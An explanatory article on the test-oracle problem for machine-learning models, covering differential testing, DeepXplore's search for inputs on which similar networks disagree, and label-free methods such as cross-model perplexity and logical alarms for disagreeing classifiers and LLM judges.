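# Using Several Similar Models as Test Oracles, and the Difficulty of Finding Them

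## Testing without known answers

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking whether the outputs are right. A test oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct, such as a specification, another program or a person looking at the screen. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is one line of arithmetic. Many programs have no reliable answer to check against, and the difficulty of telling whether their outputs are correct is called the oracle problem.

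Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, collected 694 publications on test oracles and related matters from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle gets its information. In 317, it comes from a formal specification. Another 245 derive it from other existing sources, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program or a rival program. A further 76 rely on signs of trouble that can be recognized without knowing the program's task, such as a crash, which is nearly always an error. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the outputs, so researchers can at best reduce that person's work. By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the production of test inputs, which if anything makes this last problem worse, because a machine can produce inputs far faster than a person can judge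 the results.

### Why learned models have the problem badly

A programmer writes down the rules of a payroll program, and a tester can read them. A machine-learning model is trained on examples instead. To make an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, engineers collect many pictures labelled with the right category, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a change from deduction to induction, in which the rules are derived from the data. According to the paper, the specification of such a system has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code, and most older safety standards do not apply to it.

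Engineers train a classifier because nobody can write the rule that separates cars from faces in terms of pixels. Such a rule could serve as the test oracle, but it would also leave little reason to train a model. Inspecting the trained model does not recover the rule. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepXplore* that the rules inside a neural network are mostly unknown even to its developers, who can influence them only indirectly, through the training data, the choice of features and the network's layout.

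So each expected answer has to come from a person. The correct answer to an input, supplied by a person or another trusted source, is called a label. Testers usually keep some labelled data out of training, run the model on it and count the matches. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call the oracle problem "particularly pernicious" for learned models, and its severity depends a good deal on the task. Labelling a photograph of a car takes a second. Pei and colleagues give the harder example of a model that detects malicious software. Even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it, and monitoring each file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, is too slow for large numbers of files.

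Labelled test sets are expensive, and they contain only the inputs their collectors happened to gather. When the training and test data come from the same collection, an input too rare to appear in one is probably missing from the other, so the model's behaviour on it goes untested, however careful the labelling.

### Three classifiers and one photograph

Suppose three teams each train a classifier to sort photographs into cars and faces. A tester runs the three classifiers, A, B and C, on unlabelled photographs. For one photograph, A and B output "car" and C outputs "face". Cross-referencing means testing a model by comparing its outputs with those of other models built for the same task. An input on which the models disagree, such as this photograph, is called a difference-inducing input.

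A photograph that shows either a car or a face, but not both, has only one correct label, and the models have given two. The tester can therefore conclude, without labeling the photograph, that at least one of the three models is wrong.

C is not necessarily the model at fault, because A and B could both be wrong. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its units for "nose" and "red" both respond strongly, as they might to a picture of a clown. Random test sets will hardly ever contain a clown. If A and B both learned from collections in which the red things were mostly cars, they could both make this mistake, and only C would be right.

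When all three models output "car", the photograph may show a car, or it may show a face that all three mistake for a car. The second case is a shared error, an input on which the compared models give the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it. A photograph may also fit the categories badly. If it shows a driver's face behind a windscreen, "car" and "face" are both defensible, so the models may disagree without any of them being wrong. If it shows a dog, all three models are wrong whatever they output.

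Barr and colleagues define terms for these failures by comparing a practical oracle D with a hypothetical ground truth oracle G that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An oracle that accepts outputs when the models agree is unsound because of shared errors, and incomplete because of cases like the driver. Barr and colleagues observe that, in general, no test oracle is both sound and complete, so this limitation is not unique to cross-referencing. A tester still has to know which way a given oracle fails, and unsoundness is the more dangerous failure here because the oracle does not flag shared errors.

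### From spare programs to neural networks

The idea of running several versions of a program side by side is about forty years older than its use on neural networks. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams work separately to build programs from the same specification, preferably with different algorithms and languages. A supervising program then runs all the versions and combines their outputs, usually by vote. The method was meant to make software more reliable in operation, and engineers have since used it in train switching and flight control. It depends on the conjecture that separate teams will seldom make identical mistakes, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in a 1986 experiment with discouraging results.

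In 1981, Davis and Weyuker considered how to test what they called non-testable programs, which people write to find an answer that nobody has yet. They proposed using a pseudo-oracle, a separately built second version of the program whose output stands in for the unknown correct answer. They called it "pseudo" because its output may well be wrong too. But if a different team wrote it, a mismatch is a good reason to look for a fault in one program or the other.

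Barr and colleagues express both ideas in a single formula. Run k versions on the same input, count how many of them give the most common output, and accept the result if that count reaches a threshold t. Setting t = k demands unanimity, which is the pseudo-oracle extended to any number of versions. Setting t to half of k, rounded up, gives the vote. For the photograph above, k is 3 and the most common output occurs twice. The vote needs two and accepts; the pseudo-oracle needs three and rejects. (With four models the rounded half is also two, so a tie would pass. Anybody who wants a strict majority of four should set t to 3.)

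The method got its name and much of its practical character from work on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) reports several years of this work at the computer maker DIGITAL. In differential testing, several implementations get the same input, and the tester treats differences in their results as possible faults. McKeeman's group used a generator to write random C programs, then fed each one to the compiler under test and to comparison compilers. Comparing the results meant that nobody had to work out by hand what hundreds of lines of random code should print, which would have been impossible. McKeeman describes the trade as "many computer cycles instead of human effort". Good software produces few differences, but a few per million tests are enough if the machine can run millions.

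When a test produced a difference, another program shortened the test by deleting statements, simplifying constants and making similar changes, as long as the difference remained. This could take 10,000 compilations or more, and it typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few readable ones. The faults were often very simple. One compiler treated the condition "if (1.1)" as false, though in C any nonzero number counts as true.

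Two of McKeeman's observations carry over to learned models. First, his group found new bugs every day, but most were in the comparison compilers, which DIGITAL had no interest in repairing. A difference between models may likewise come from a fault in a comparison model, while the model being tested is correct. Second, some differences are not faults. The C standard leaves certain constructs to the compiler writer's discretion, so two compilers can disagree and both be correct. The group partly dealt with this by rerunning each suspicious program with checks around its arithmetic and discarding it if it broke the standard's rules.

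McKeeman also found that developers disliked differential testing. Automatically finding more bugs doesn't help a team that already has a long list of known ones, so McKeeman recommends the method for software whose quality is already under control.

Pei and colleagues brought the approach to neural networks in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree. In their example, several self-driving systems are given the same view of the road. If one steers left and the others steer right, one of the systems is probably wrong. DeepXplore came out when research on testing machine-learning systems was growing. Of the publications on the subject that Zhang and colleagues counted up to June 2019, 85 per cent had appeared since 2016.

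When two C compilers disagreed, McKeeman's group could consult the C standard to see which was right. No such document exists for photographs, so when image classifiers disagree, a person has to look at the picture. Comparing classifiers still reduces the number of pictures a person has to check. If three classifiers disagree on 400 pictures out of 10,000, labeling those 400 will expose every error in the set except those where all three give the same wrong answer.

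### Finding faults, estimating error rates, combining outputs

People compare similar models for three different purposes, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

If a tester wants to find individual faults, the test produces a list of inputs for somebody to examine. The inputs can come from any source, however odd, and a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to dismiss it.

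A tester may instead want to estimate a model's error rate, the share of inputs on which it is wrong. In McKeeman's version for compilers, the tester runs a million tests on a set of competing products, assumes the majority is right, and counts each product's failures. The developers of the failing compilers can then fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong. The rate applies to ordinary use only if the tests resemble ordinary use, which pictures chosen because the models disagree on them do not.

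The remaining purpose is to combine outputs to get a better answer than a single model would give, as N-version programming does. Machine-learning engineers call this an ensemble. It is a way of running a system, and it need not identify which member is faulty.

Suppose the disputed photograph does show the clown, so C is right. A tester looking for faults sends the picture to a person, who labels it "face", and the error is correctly counted against A and B. A tester estimating error rates by majority vote wrongly counts the error against C. An ensemble outputs "car", and probably nobody looks at the picture. Evidence that voting improves accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a majority can identify which model is wrong, and a method that finds thousands of faults may be useless for estimating how often a model fails.

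### Models and the libraries that run them

A wrong output can have causes other than the model's training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bug may be in the data, in the learning program that the developers wrote, or in the framework, the library of ready-made routines (such as PyTorch or TensorFlow) that the program runs on. Testers also use differential testing on these libraries, which is easy to confuse with using it on models.

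To test libraries, an engineer runs one trained model, with its parameters fixed, in two frameworks on the same photograph. The results should match apart from rounding, and a larger gap points to a fault in one library or in the conversion between them. The libraries can agree perfectly even if the model is wrong about what the photograph shows. To test models, the engineer needs models that were trained separately. Some disagreement between these is normal, and it reveals that at least one of them is wrong about the photograph. The engineer can't simply copy the model, as in library testing, because the copy would repeat every error of the original.

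### Two conditions

Cross-referencing requires comparable models. A comparable model does the same task as the model under test, accepts the same inputs, gives outputs that a tester can match, and is about as accurate. Similar accuracy matters because if C were wrong on a third of all photographs, it would cause most of the disagreements, and a tester interested in A would mostly be labelling C's mistakes. McKeeman had competing compilers for the C language, all written to one published standard, but the owner of a specialised model may have no comparable model to use.

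The models must also not all fail together. Ideally, their errors are independent, meaning that one model's error on an input makes another's no more or less likely. Suppose that A, B and C are each wrong on 10 per cent of photographs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the photographs, or one in a thousand. They disagree on 27 per cent of the photographs, and comparing their answers exposes 99 per cent of A's errors. If all three are wrong on exactly the same photographs, they never disagree and comparison exposes none of the errors. A tester without labels could then take the models for flawless, although each is only 90 per cent accurate.

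## How outputs are compared and a fault is assigned

A tester with comparable models runs them all on the same input, puts their outputs into a common form, decides whether the outputs differ, and decides which model is at fault. The first step is mechanical, but the others involve choices, and a poor choice can cause many false alarms or hide errors that the comparison should have exposed.

### Matching the outputs

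Class labels are the easiest outputs to compare. A classifier produces a number for each category, which can usually be read as a probability, and the tester keeps the category with the highest number. If one model calls a category "automobile" and another calls it "car", a translation table can match them. Matching is harder if one model separates taxis from other cars and the other does not. The tester then has to merge the finer categories and can no longer test whether the first model distinguishes taxis from other cars.

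Keeping only the top category also discards information. The comparison treats outputs of 51 and 49 per cent for "car" as a disagreement, though they are nearly identical, and outputs of 51 and 99 per cent as an agreement.

Models that output numbers almost never output exactly the same number, so the tester needs a tolerance. Steering is the usual example. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) uses three public steering models whose outputs range from −1 (25 degrees left) to +1 (25 degrees right), so a gap of 0.2 is 5 degrees. If another model outputs degrees, or uses positive numbers for left, the tester has to convert its outputs before comparing them. Otherwise the models will seem to disagree at every bend.

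*Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) counts a predicted angle as correct if it is within 5 degrees of the right one, since human drivers also vary a little, and mentions another group that allowed 6. Two correct models can therefore differ by up to twice the tolerance. If the right course is straight ahead, model A can steer 5 degrees left and model B 5 degrees right, and both are acceptable even though they are 10 degrees apart. Only a larger gap proves that at least one of them is wrong. A tester who flags every gap above 5 degrees will catch more errors than one who flags only gaps above 10, but some of the flags will be false alarms.

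Researchers have set such thresholds in different ways. *DeepRoad* (2018) compares how a single model steers on a road picture and on the same picture in different weather. It counts only differences above an error bound, because a small change of angle may still be safe. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a Tesla that carried a second steering network alongside the manufacturer's Autopilot. The researchers added up the differences between the two systems over one second, or 30 samples, and flagged a disagreement when the sum passed a threshold, so that a lasting difference mattered more than one odd reading.

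A tester can avoid choosing a tolerance by comparing only directions, as in Pei and colleagues' example of one car steering left while the others steer right. But then 1 degree left and 1 degree right count as a disagreement, while 2 and 20 degrees right do not.

Free-text answers are the hardest to compare. One language model may answer "Shakespeare" when asked who wrote *Hamlet*, and another may answer "The play is by William Shakespeare". Both are right, but a program that compares the two strings reports a difference. The simplest remedy is to restrict the form of the answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had language models answer multiple-choice questions with a single token (a word or part of a word). For arithmetic problems, the researchers extracted only the final number from each answer.

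If the answers have to remain free-form, the tester can group them by meaning, using another language model to judge whether one answer implies the other. Gorbett and Jana tried a method of this kind on repeated answers from one model, and the grouping would work the same way on answers from several models. But the judging model also makes mistakes. It can cause a false alarm by mistaking a paraphrase for a contradiction, or hide a real disagreement by missing a "not".

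A tester can compare programs by running them on the same inputs and comparing the results, instead of comparing their text. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programs that a language model writes for the same task. It calculates "incoherence", a lower bound on the probability that a program is wrong, from the differences in the programs' behaviour. On an average task, the method identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs, with no reported false positives.

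Better matching does not help when a question has several right answers. For example, if a question asks for a prime number below ten, 3 and 7 are both right even though they differ. The arguments that follow assume that each input has exactly one correct answer and that the tester can recognize when two outputs are the same.

### What a disagreement proves

Two models can then produce four outcomes. Take a photograph of a face, and classifiers that choose between cars, faces and dogs:

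| Outcome | Example outputs | Do the outputs differ? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | face, face | No | 0 |
| One wrong | face, car | Yes | 1 |
| Both wrong, differently | car, dog | Yes | 2 |
| Both wrong, alike | car, car | No | 2 |

The tester sees only whether the outputs differ. A difference means that at least one model is wrong, but when the outputs match, the models may both be right or may both have made the same error. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong answer, so if both models are wrong, their outputs always match.

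In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry between disagreement and agreement. The logic is used to work out which scores the models could have earned, given their answers. If two models answer even one question differently, they cannot both have scored 100 per cent. If all their answers match, their scores must be equal but could be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

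The same reasoning gives a numerical bound. Suppose models A and B disagree on a fraction d of the inputs, and their error rates are e₁ and e₂. Every disputed input contains an error by A, an error by B or both, so there cannot be more disputed inputs than errors. Dividing by the number of inputs gives

d ≤ e₁ + e₂.

If two models disagree on 12 per cent of inputs, the tester can conclude without any labels that their error rates add up to at least 12 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong on 6 per cent or more.

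The disagreement rate gives no useful upper limit on the error rate, because the models may share any number of errors that comparison doesn't reveal. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, consider a network trained twice on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. In principle, the two versions can disagree at any rate from zero to twice their error rate. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, give the extreme example of a learning method that always produces the same constant answer, so that its models never disagree, however often they are wrong.

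Madani and colleagues also prove a slightly tighter bound for yes-or-no tasks when both models are trained by the same method on separately drawn data. Suppose a share eₓ of such models gets input x wrong. Two models drawn at random then disagree on x with probability 2eₓ(1 − eₓ). Averaged over all inputs, this is at most 2e(1 − e), where e is the average error rate, because disagreement is lower when errors are concentrated on the same hard inputs. A disagreement rate of 18 per cent therefore implies an average error rate of at least 10 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under the simpler bound.

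### A thousand photographs

Suppose A and B sort 1,000 photographs into cars and faces, and each is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, B is wrong on about a tenth of the photographs that A gets wrong, so they share 10 errors. Each model is wrong alone on another 90, so they disagree on 180 photographs. A tester who labels those 180 finds 90 of A's 100 errors.

Now suppose the two models share 50 errors. Each is wrong alone on only 50 photographs, so they disagree on 100, and labelling those 100 exposes half of A's errors. The models disagree less often than before even though they are no more accurate.

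In both cases, the two models make 200 errors in total. Each photograph they disagree on accounts for one error, and each photograph they both get wrong accounts for two, so the number they both get wrong is (200 − 180)/2 = 10 in the first case and (200 − 100)/2 = 50 in the second. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) states the general rule that, for yes-or-no classifiers, the rate at which two models are both wrong equals their average error rate minus half their disagreement rate. A tester can observe the disagreement rate but not the error rate, and so cannot use this rule to calculate how many errors the comparison missed.

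When there are more than two categories, two models that disagree about a photograph may both be wrong. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) therefore separates disagreements where one model is right from those where both are wrong.

### Alarms without an answer key

Corrada-Emmanuel's logic can also use the models' answer totals, by listing every score that the totals allow. For example, a model might answer ten yes-or-no questions with four yeses and six noes. Before the totals are known, there are 286 possible combinations of correct yeses, correct noes and questions whose true answer is yes. Afterwards there are 35, since anywhere from zero to four yeses may be right, and anywhere from zero to six noes, which makes 5 × 7 combinations. These include both a perfect score and a score of zero, so one model's totals don't show how accurate it is. With two models, however, the totals may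 rule out every combination in which both meet a minimum standard.

Corrada-Emmanuel's example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbots' answers, *a* and *b*, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Two judges compared 25 such pairs. The benchmark's authors, voting as a panel, chose *a* 5 times and *b* 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4 chose *a* 4 times and *b* 18 times, and declared 3 ties.

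Whatever the right answers were, GPT-4 and the panel could not both have been right on more than two-thirds of the true a's, of the true b's and of the true ties. If they had been, there could be at most five true a's, because GPT-4 chose a only four times. There could be at most 14 true b's, because the panel chose b ten times, and at most four true ties, because GPT-4 declared three. That adds up to 23, but there were 25 pairs.

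Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any standard above 46 per cent, but that figure seems too low. If the answer key contained six a's, 15 b's and four ties, both judges could have produced the published totals and still been right on at least two-thirds of each category. An alarm that uses only the totals should therefore not go off for any standard below two-thirds.

The totals can also hide an obvious conflict. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes two hypothetical judges who each choose "a" ten times and declare ten ties, but never give the same verdict on the same pair. Their identical totals raise no alarm, but comparing their verdicts pair by pair would raise one.

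An alarm is never a false positive, provided that the questions have right answers. For MT-Bench this is doubtful, since its human experts agreed only about 80 per cent of the time. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) works out the method for yes-or-no tasks and compares it to a smoke detector, which can't identify what is burning. The method can prove that at least one classifier falls below the standard, but never that all of them meet it. It generally can't identify which classifier is bad either, because that may depend on which answer key is correct.

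### Deciding which model is wrong

When two models disagree, their outputs alone cannot show which is wrong. If A outputs "car" and B outputs "face", the tester has as much reason to blame A as B. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) lists this as one of the main problems of differential testing.

The most dependable way to assign the fault is to have a person label the disputed input. The models' past accuracy also helps. If A is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no inputs and B on 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, A is at fault in only about one dispute in six. But measuring that accuracy also requires labels.

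A third model makes a vote possible. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no inputs, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

The majority vote is wrong on 2.8 per cent of inputs, compared with 10 per cent for a single model. It is less reliable for assigning faults. The models disagree on 27 per cent of inputs, and in a tenth of those cases the majority is wrong, so the fault is assigned to the wrong model. These figures are too optimistic if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

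If three models each err independently at rate p on a two-category task, their majority vote errs at rate 3p² − 2p³. Voting stops helping when p reaches one half, and above that the majority does worse than a single model. With more than two categories, the three models may all give different answers, leaving no majority. For numeric outputs such as steering angles, a tester can take the median as the reference and measure how far each model is from it.

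Pei and colleagues used majority votes to label pictures that DeepXplore had generated, on the stated assumption that the majority is more likely to be right. After training three small networks on 60,000 handwritten digits, they added 100 of the new pictures to the training data and trained the networks a little longer. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more than it did with random pictures or with pictures designed to fool a network.

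In this experiment the assumption was fairly safe. All three networks were at least 98 per cent accurate, and each picture started as a digit on which they agreed. DeepXplore then made the picture lighter or darker until one network gave a different answer. Changing the brightness doesn't change which digit is shown, so the networks that kept their answer were probably right. A tester who finds a disputed photograph in an ordinary collection has no earlier version on which the networks agreed.

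### Measuring how strongly two models disagree

So far, two outputs have either matched or not. Gorbett and Jana measure the degree of disagreement between two language models. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. In their method, one model, the generator, answers a question. A second model, the verifier, then reads the question and the answer without writing anything, and the tester looks up the probability that it assigned to each token of the answer. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gives "1942" a low probability, which is a sign that the answer may be wrong. (The year was 1941.)

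Gorbett and Jana call their main score cross-model perplexity, or CMP. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

CMP = exp[ −(1/T) Σₜ log pᵥ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ],

where pᵥ is the verifier's probability for a token, given the question and the answer so far. This is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.5, CMP is 2. If the probability is 0.01, CMP is 100. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and CMP is 10.

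Their other score, cross-model entropy or CME, measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over all the tokens w in its vocabulary:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w pᵥ(w | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log pᵥ(w | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

At any position, the entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each. Suppose the verifier gives option B of a multiple-choice question a probability of 97 per cent, and the generator answers C. CMP is high because C was improbable, but CME is low because nearly all the probability is on one option. For a one-token answer, CME is the same whatever the generator answers, since the entropy at each position depends only on the text before it. It measures the verifier's uncertainty about the question, which is only indirect evidence that the generator is wrong.

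Gorbett and Jana tested seven fairly small models from five families: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion, Gemma-3 with 270 million, and Mistral and OLMo-3 with 7 billion each. For each benchmark, they formed 14 or 15 generator-verifier pairs and used up to 2,000 questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, TriviaQA has factual questions with or without a supporting passage, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems.

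They judged each score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer scores above every right one. The table gives averages over all pairs. For comparison, it includes the generator's own entropy, a measure of its uncertainty that needs no second model.

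| Benchmark | CMP | CME | Generator's own entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.727 | 0.625 | 0.595 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA, without passage | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| GSM8K | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.584 |

On MMLU, CMP scored 0.73 against 0.59 for the generator's own entropy, and beat it in 12 of the 15 pairs. Its advantage on GSM8K was small. On TriviaQA, CME was barely ahead of the generator's own entropy when the questions came with a passage, and neither CMP nor CME beat it when they didn't. The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral's answers to TriviaQA questions with a passage. The two models were almost equally accurate, but CMP scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana think both models lacked the same knowledge.

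CMP can also rise when an answer is correct, because the verifier may give the generator's phrasing a low probability if it would have worded the answer differently. CME is less sensitive to wording.

A graded score is also less effective at detecting errors that the models share. With OLMo answering MMLU questions and Llama-3-8B checking the answers, average CMP was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both models were right. It was far lower when both were wrong than when only OLMo was, because the verifier tends to give a high probability to a mistake it would make itself.

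Gorbett and Jana conclude that a different model of similar size to the generator is enough as a verifier, because on MMLU they found no significant correlation between AUROC and the gap in accuracy between the two models (0.12, p = 0.71). On TriviaQA with a passage, however, AUROC rose with the gap (a correlation of 0.63, p = 0.03), probably because the verifier has to know facts that the generator doesn't.

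On MMLU, the verifier's own accuracy seems to matter more than how much more accurate it is than the generator. No pair had a verifier less accurate than its generator, and CMP scored only 0.58 in the two pairs with practically equal accuracy. With the two best models as verifiers, which answered 62 and 72 per cent of the questions correctly, CMP scored between 0.69 and 0.90. In the four pairs whose verifier got 56 per cent or less, it scored at most 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-1B were both far more accurate than Gemma, which answered only 24 per cent correctly, but with Gemma as the generator, CMP's AUROC was 0.83 with Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier and 0.56 with Llama-3-1B. So the verifier has to be reasonably good at the task, but it need not be much better than the generator.

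Gorbett and Jana also tried the plain method of having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers match. Among pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, this method beat both graded scores on all four benchmarks. The gap was negligible on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749 for CMP) but large on GSM8K (0.898 against 0.623). The graded scores take less compute, because the verifier reads the whole answer in one pass instead of writing a solution token by token. That matters to a company that wants to check every reply its chatbot sends, but a tester with a fixed set of inputs usually has enough compute to let both models answer and compare the results.

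## Generating inputs that make models disagree

A tester can run comparable models on unlabelled inputs and label only those on which the models disagree. Accurate models will have few disagreements, because models that are nearly always right about a kind of picture must nearly always agree about it (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019, *Controversial stimuli*). In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) describe two classifiers of handwritten digits that are 99.26 and 99.50 per cent accurate and disagree on 82 of the 10,000 pictures in the standard test set.

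A person can label 82 disputed pictures in a few minutes, but the test set contains no more of them. At the same rate of disagreement, finding another 100 would take about 12,000 new pictures.

Choosing ordinary inputs more carefully may not help either. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compares six networks by how well they predict people's judgments of how different two faces look. Pairs of faces that the researchers designed to make the networks disagree showed one network to be better than all the others, but random and systematically chosen pairs did not.

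Adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly so that a particular model gets them wrong, are another source of inputs, but they can produce few disagreements. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial digits made the compared models disagree, so a tester who wants disagreements has to search for them directly.

### How DeepXplore searches

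DeepXplore, the 2017 tool that brought differential testing to neural networks, starts with a picture that the networks agree on and changes it until they disagree. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, units that each output a number. Because the calculation is smooth, a program can work out how much any output would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the pixels. DeepXplore uses gradients to adjust the picture while keeping the networks' parameters fixed, whereas training uses them to adjust the parameters.

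The search begins with a seed, an unlabelled picture that all the networks put in the same class, c. DeepXplore picks one network, j, at random. It then tries to lower that network's confidence in c while keeping the other networks' confidence high, which means maximizing

obj₁(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c].

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c for picture x. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on lowering network j's confidence in c and less on preserving the other networks' confidence.

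Suppose classifiers A, B and C each give a picture of a red car a 95 per cent probability of being a car, and DeepXplore picks C as the model to make disagree. With λ₁ = 1, the objective starts at 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.95. If a darker version of the picture gets 93 per cent from A, 90 from B and 45 from C, the objective rises to 1.38. The search succeeds because C now outputs "face" while A and B still output "car".

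Pei and colleagues worried that a search for differences alone would keep finding the same fault in different forms. They therefore added a second term, fₙ(x), the output of a randomly chosen neuron n that no earlier test has activated. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. The joint objective is

obj(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x),

where λ₂ sets how much the search cares about unused neurons compared with disagreement.

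DeepXplore increases this objective by gradient ascent. In each round, it calculates the gradient, modifies it to satisfy any realism constraints, and moves the picture a small step in the resulting direction. When network j's answer differs from the others', DeepXplore saves the picture, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed. It stops when the tests have activated a chosen share of the neurons.

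The constraints are there to keep the altered inputs realistic. For pictures, Pei and colleagues used three:

- The lighting constraint makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.
- A single rectangle, which DeepXplore can place anywhere, imitates something blocking part of the camera.
- Many tiny black patches imitate dirt on the lens.

For Android apps, DeepXplore adds entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests. It doesn't delete entries or change the code, so the app still works and a malicious app stays malicious.

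The lighting constraint greatly simplifies the search. The gradient determines only whether the whole picture gets brighter or darker, not a separate change for every pixel. A tester could find much the same pictures without a gradient by trying each level of brightness in turn.

### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, and had trained some of the networks themselves. For each network, they ran DeepXplore on 2,000 randomly chosen seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest number of difference-inducing inputs among the three networks for each dataset.

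| Task | Differences found from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 827 to 1,968 |
| General photographs (ImageNet) | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering from road pictures | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 for all three |

Even the lowest of these figures is about two-fifths of the seeds. Each digit network was more than 98 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, so the search found disagreements far more often than ordinary testing would. On average, the search took about a second per input on a laptop.

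The researchers also used these inputs to find mislabelled training data. They trained one digit network on clean data and a second on data in which 30 per cent of the nines were labelled as 1. They generated pictures that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, then looked for the training pictures most similar to them. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled pictures. The experiment shows that a disagreement between models can be traced to its cause, but it needed a network trained on clean data, which somebody with a corrupted dataset may not have.

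### How alike two networks can be

The search should get harder as the networks become more alike, and fail if they are identical. To measure how different they must be, Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network, for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on 60,000 pictures. They then made variants that each differed from it in one respect and counted the rounds of gradient ascent before the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds. They stopped each search after 1,000 rounds if the networks still agreed.

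| What differs from the original | Size of difference | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | 1 | none found in 1,000 |
| | 100 | 616 |
| | 1,000 | 504 |
| | 10,000 | 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1 | 70 |
| | 2 | 54 |
| | 3 | 33 |
| | 4 | 19 |
| Training epochs | 5 | 454 |
| | 10 | 434 |
| | 20 | 349 |
| | 40 | 210 |

A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole picture. The search failed only when the networks were identical or their training sets differed by a single picture. Pei and colleagues reasonably conclude that DeepXplore can find inputs on which networks disagree even when the differences between them are very small.

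The kind of difference between the networks also matters. The search found an input they disagreed on almost four times as fast when one network had an extra filter per layer than when their training sets differed by 10,000 pictures. One possible reason is that a network with extra filters can't start training from the same random parameters as the original, whereas the other variants could.

A failed search for disagreements doesn't show that the models are correct. If two networks have learned the same wrong boundary between threes and sevens, finding an input they classify differently can be as hard as if both had learned the right one.

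### From a difference to a fault

DeepXplore counts differences between the networks' outputs as erroneous behaviours. This is fair if the seed shows a car and the altered picture still clearly shows a car. But the search alters the picture to make the networks disagree, and may produce one that has no clear right answer. The lighting constraint keeps pixel values within their normal range, but still allows a dim photograph to become almost black. A rectangle added to the picture can cover the only part that identifies the object.

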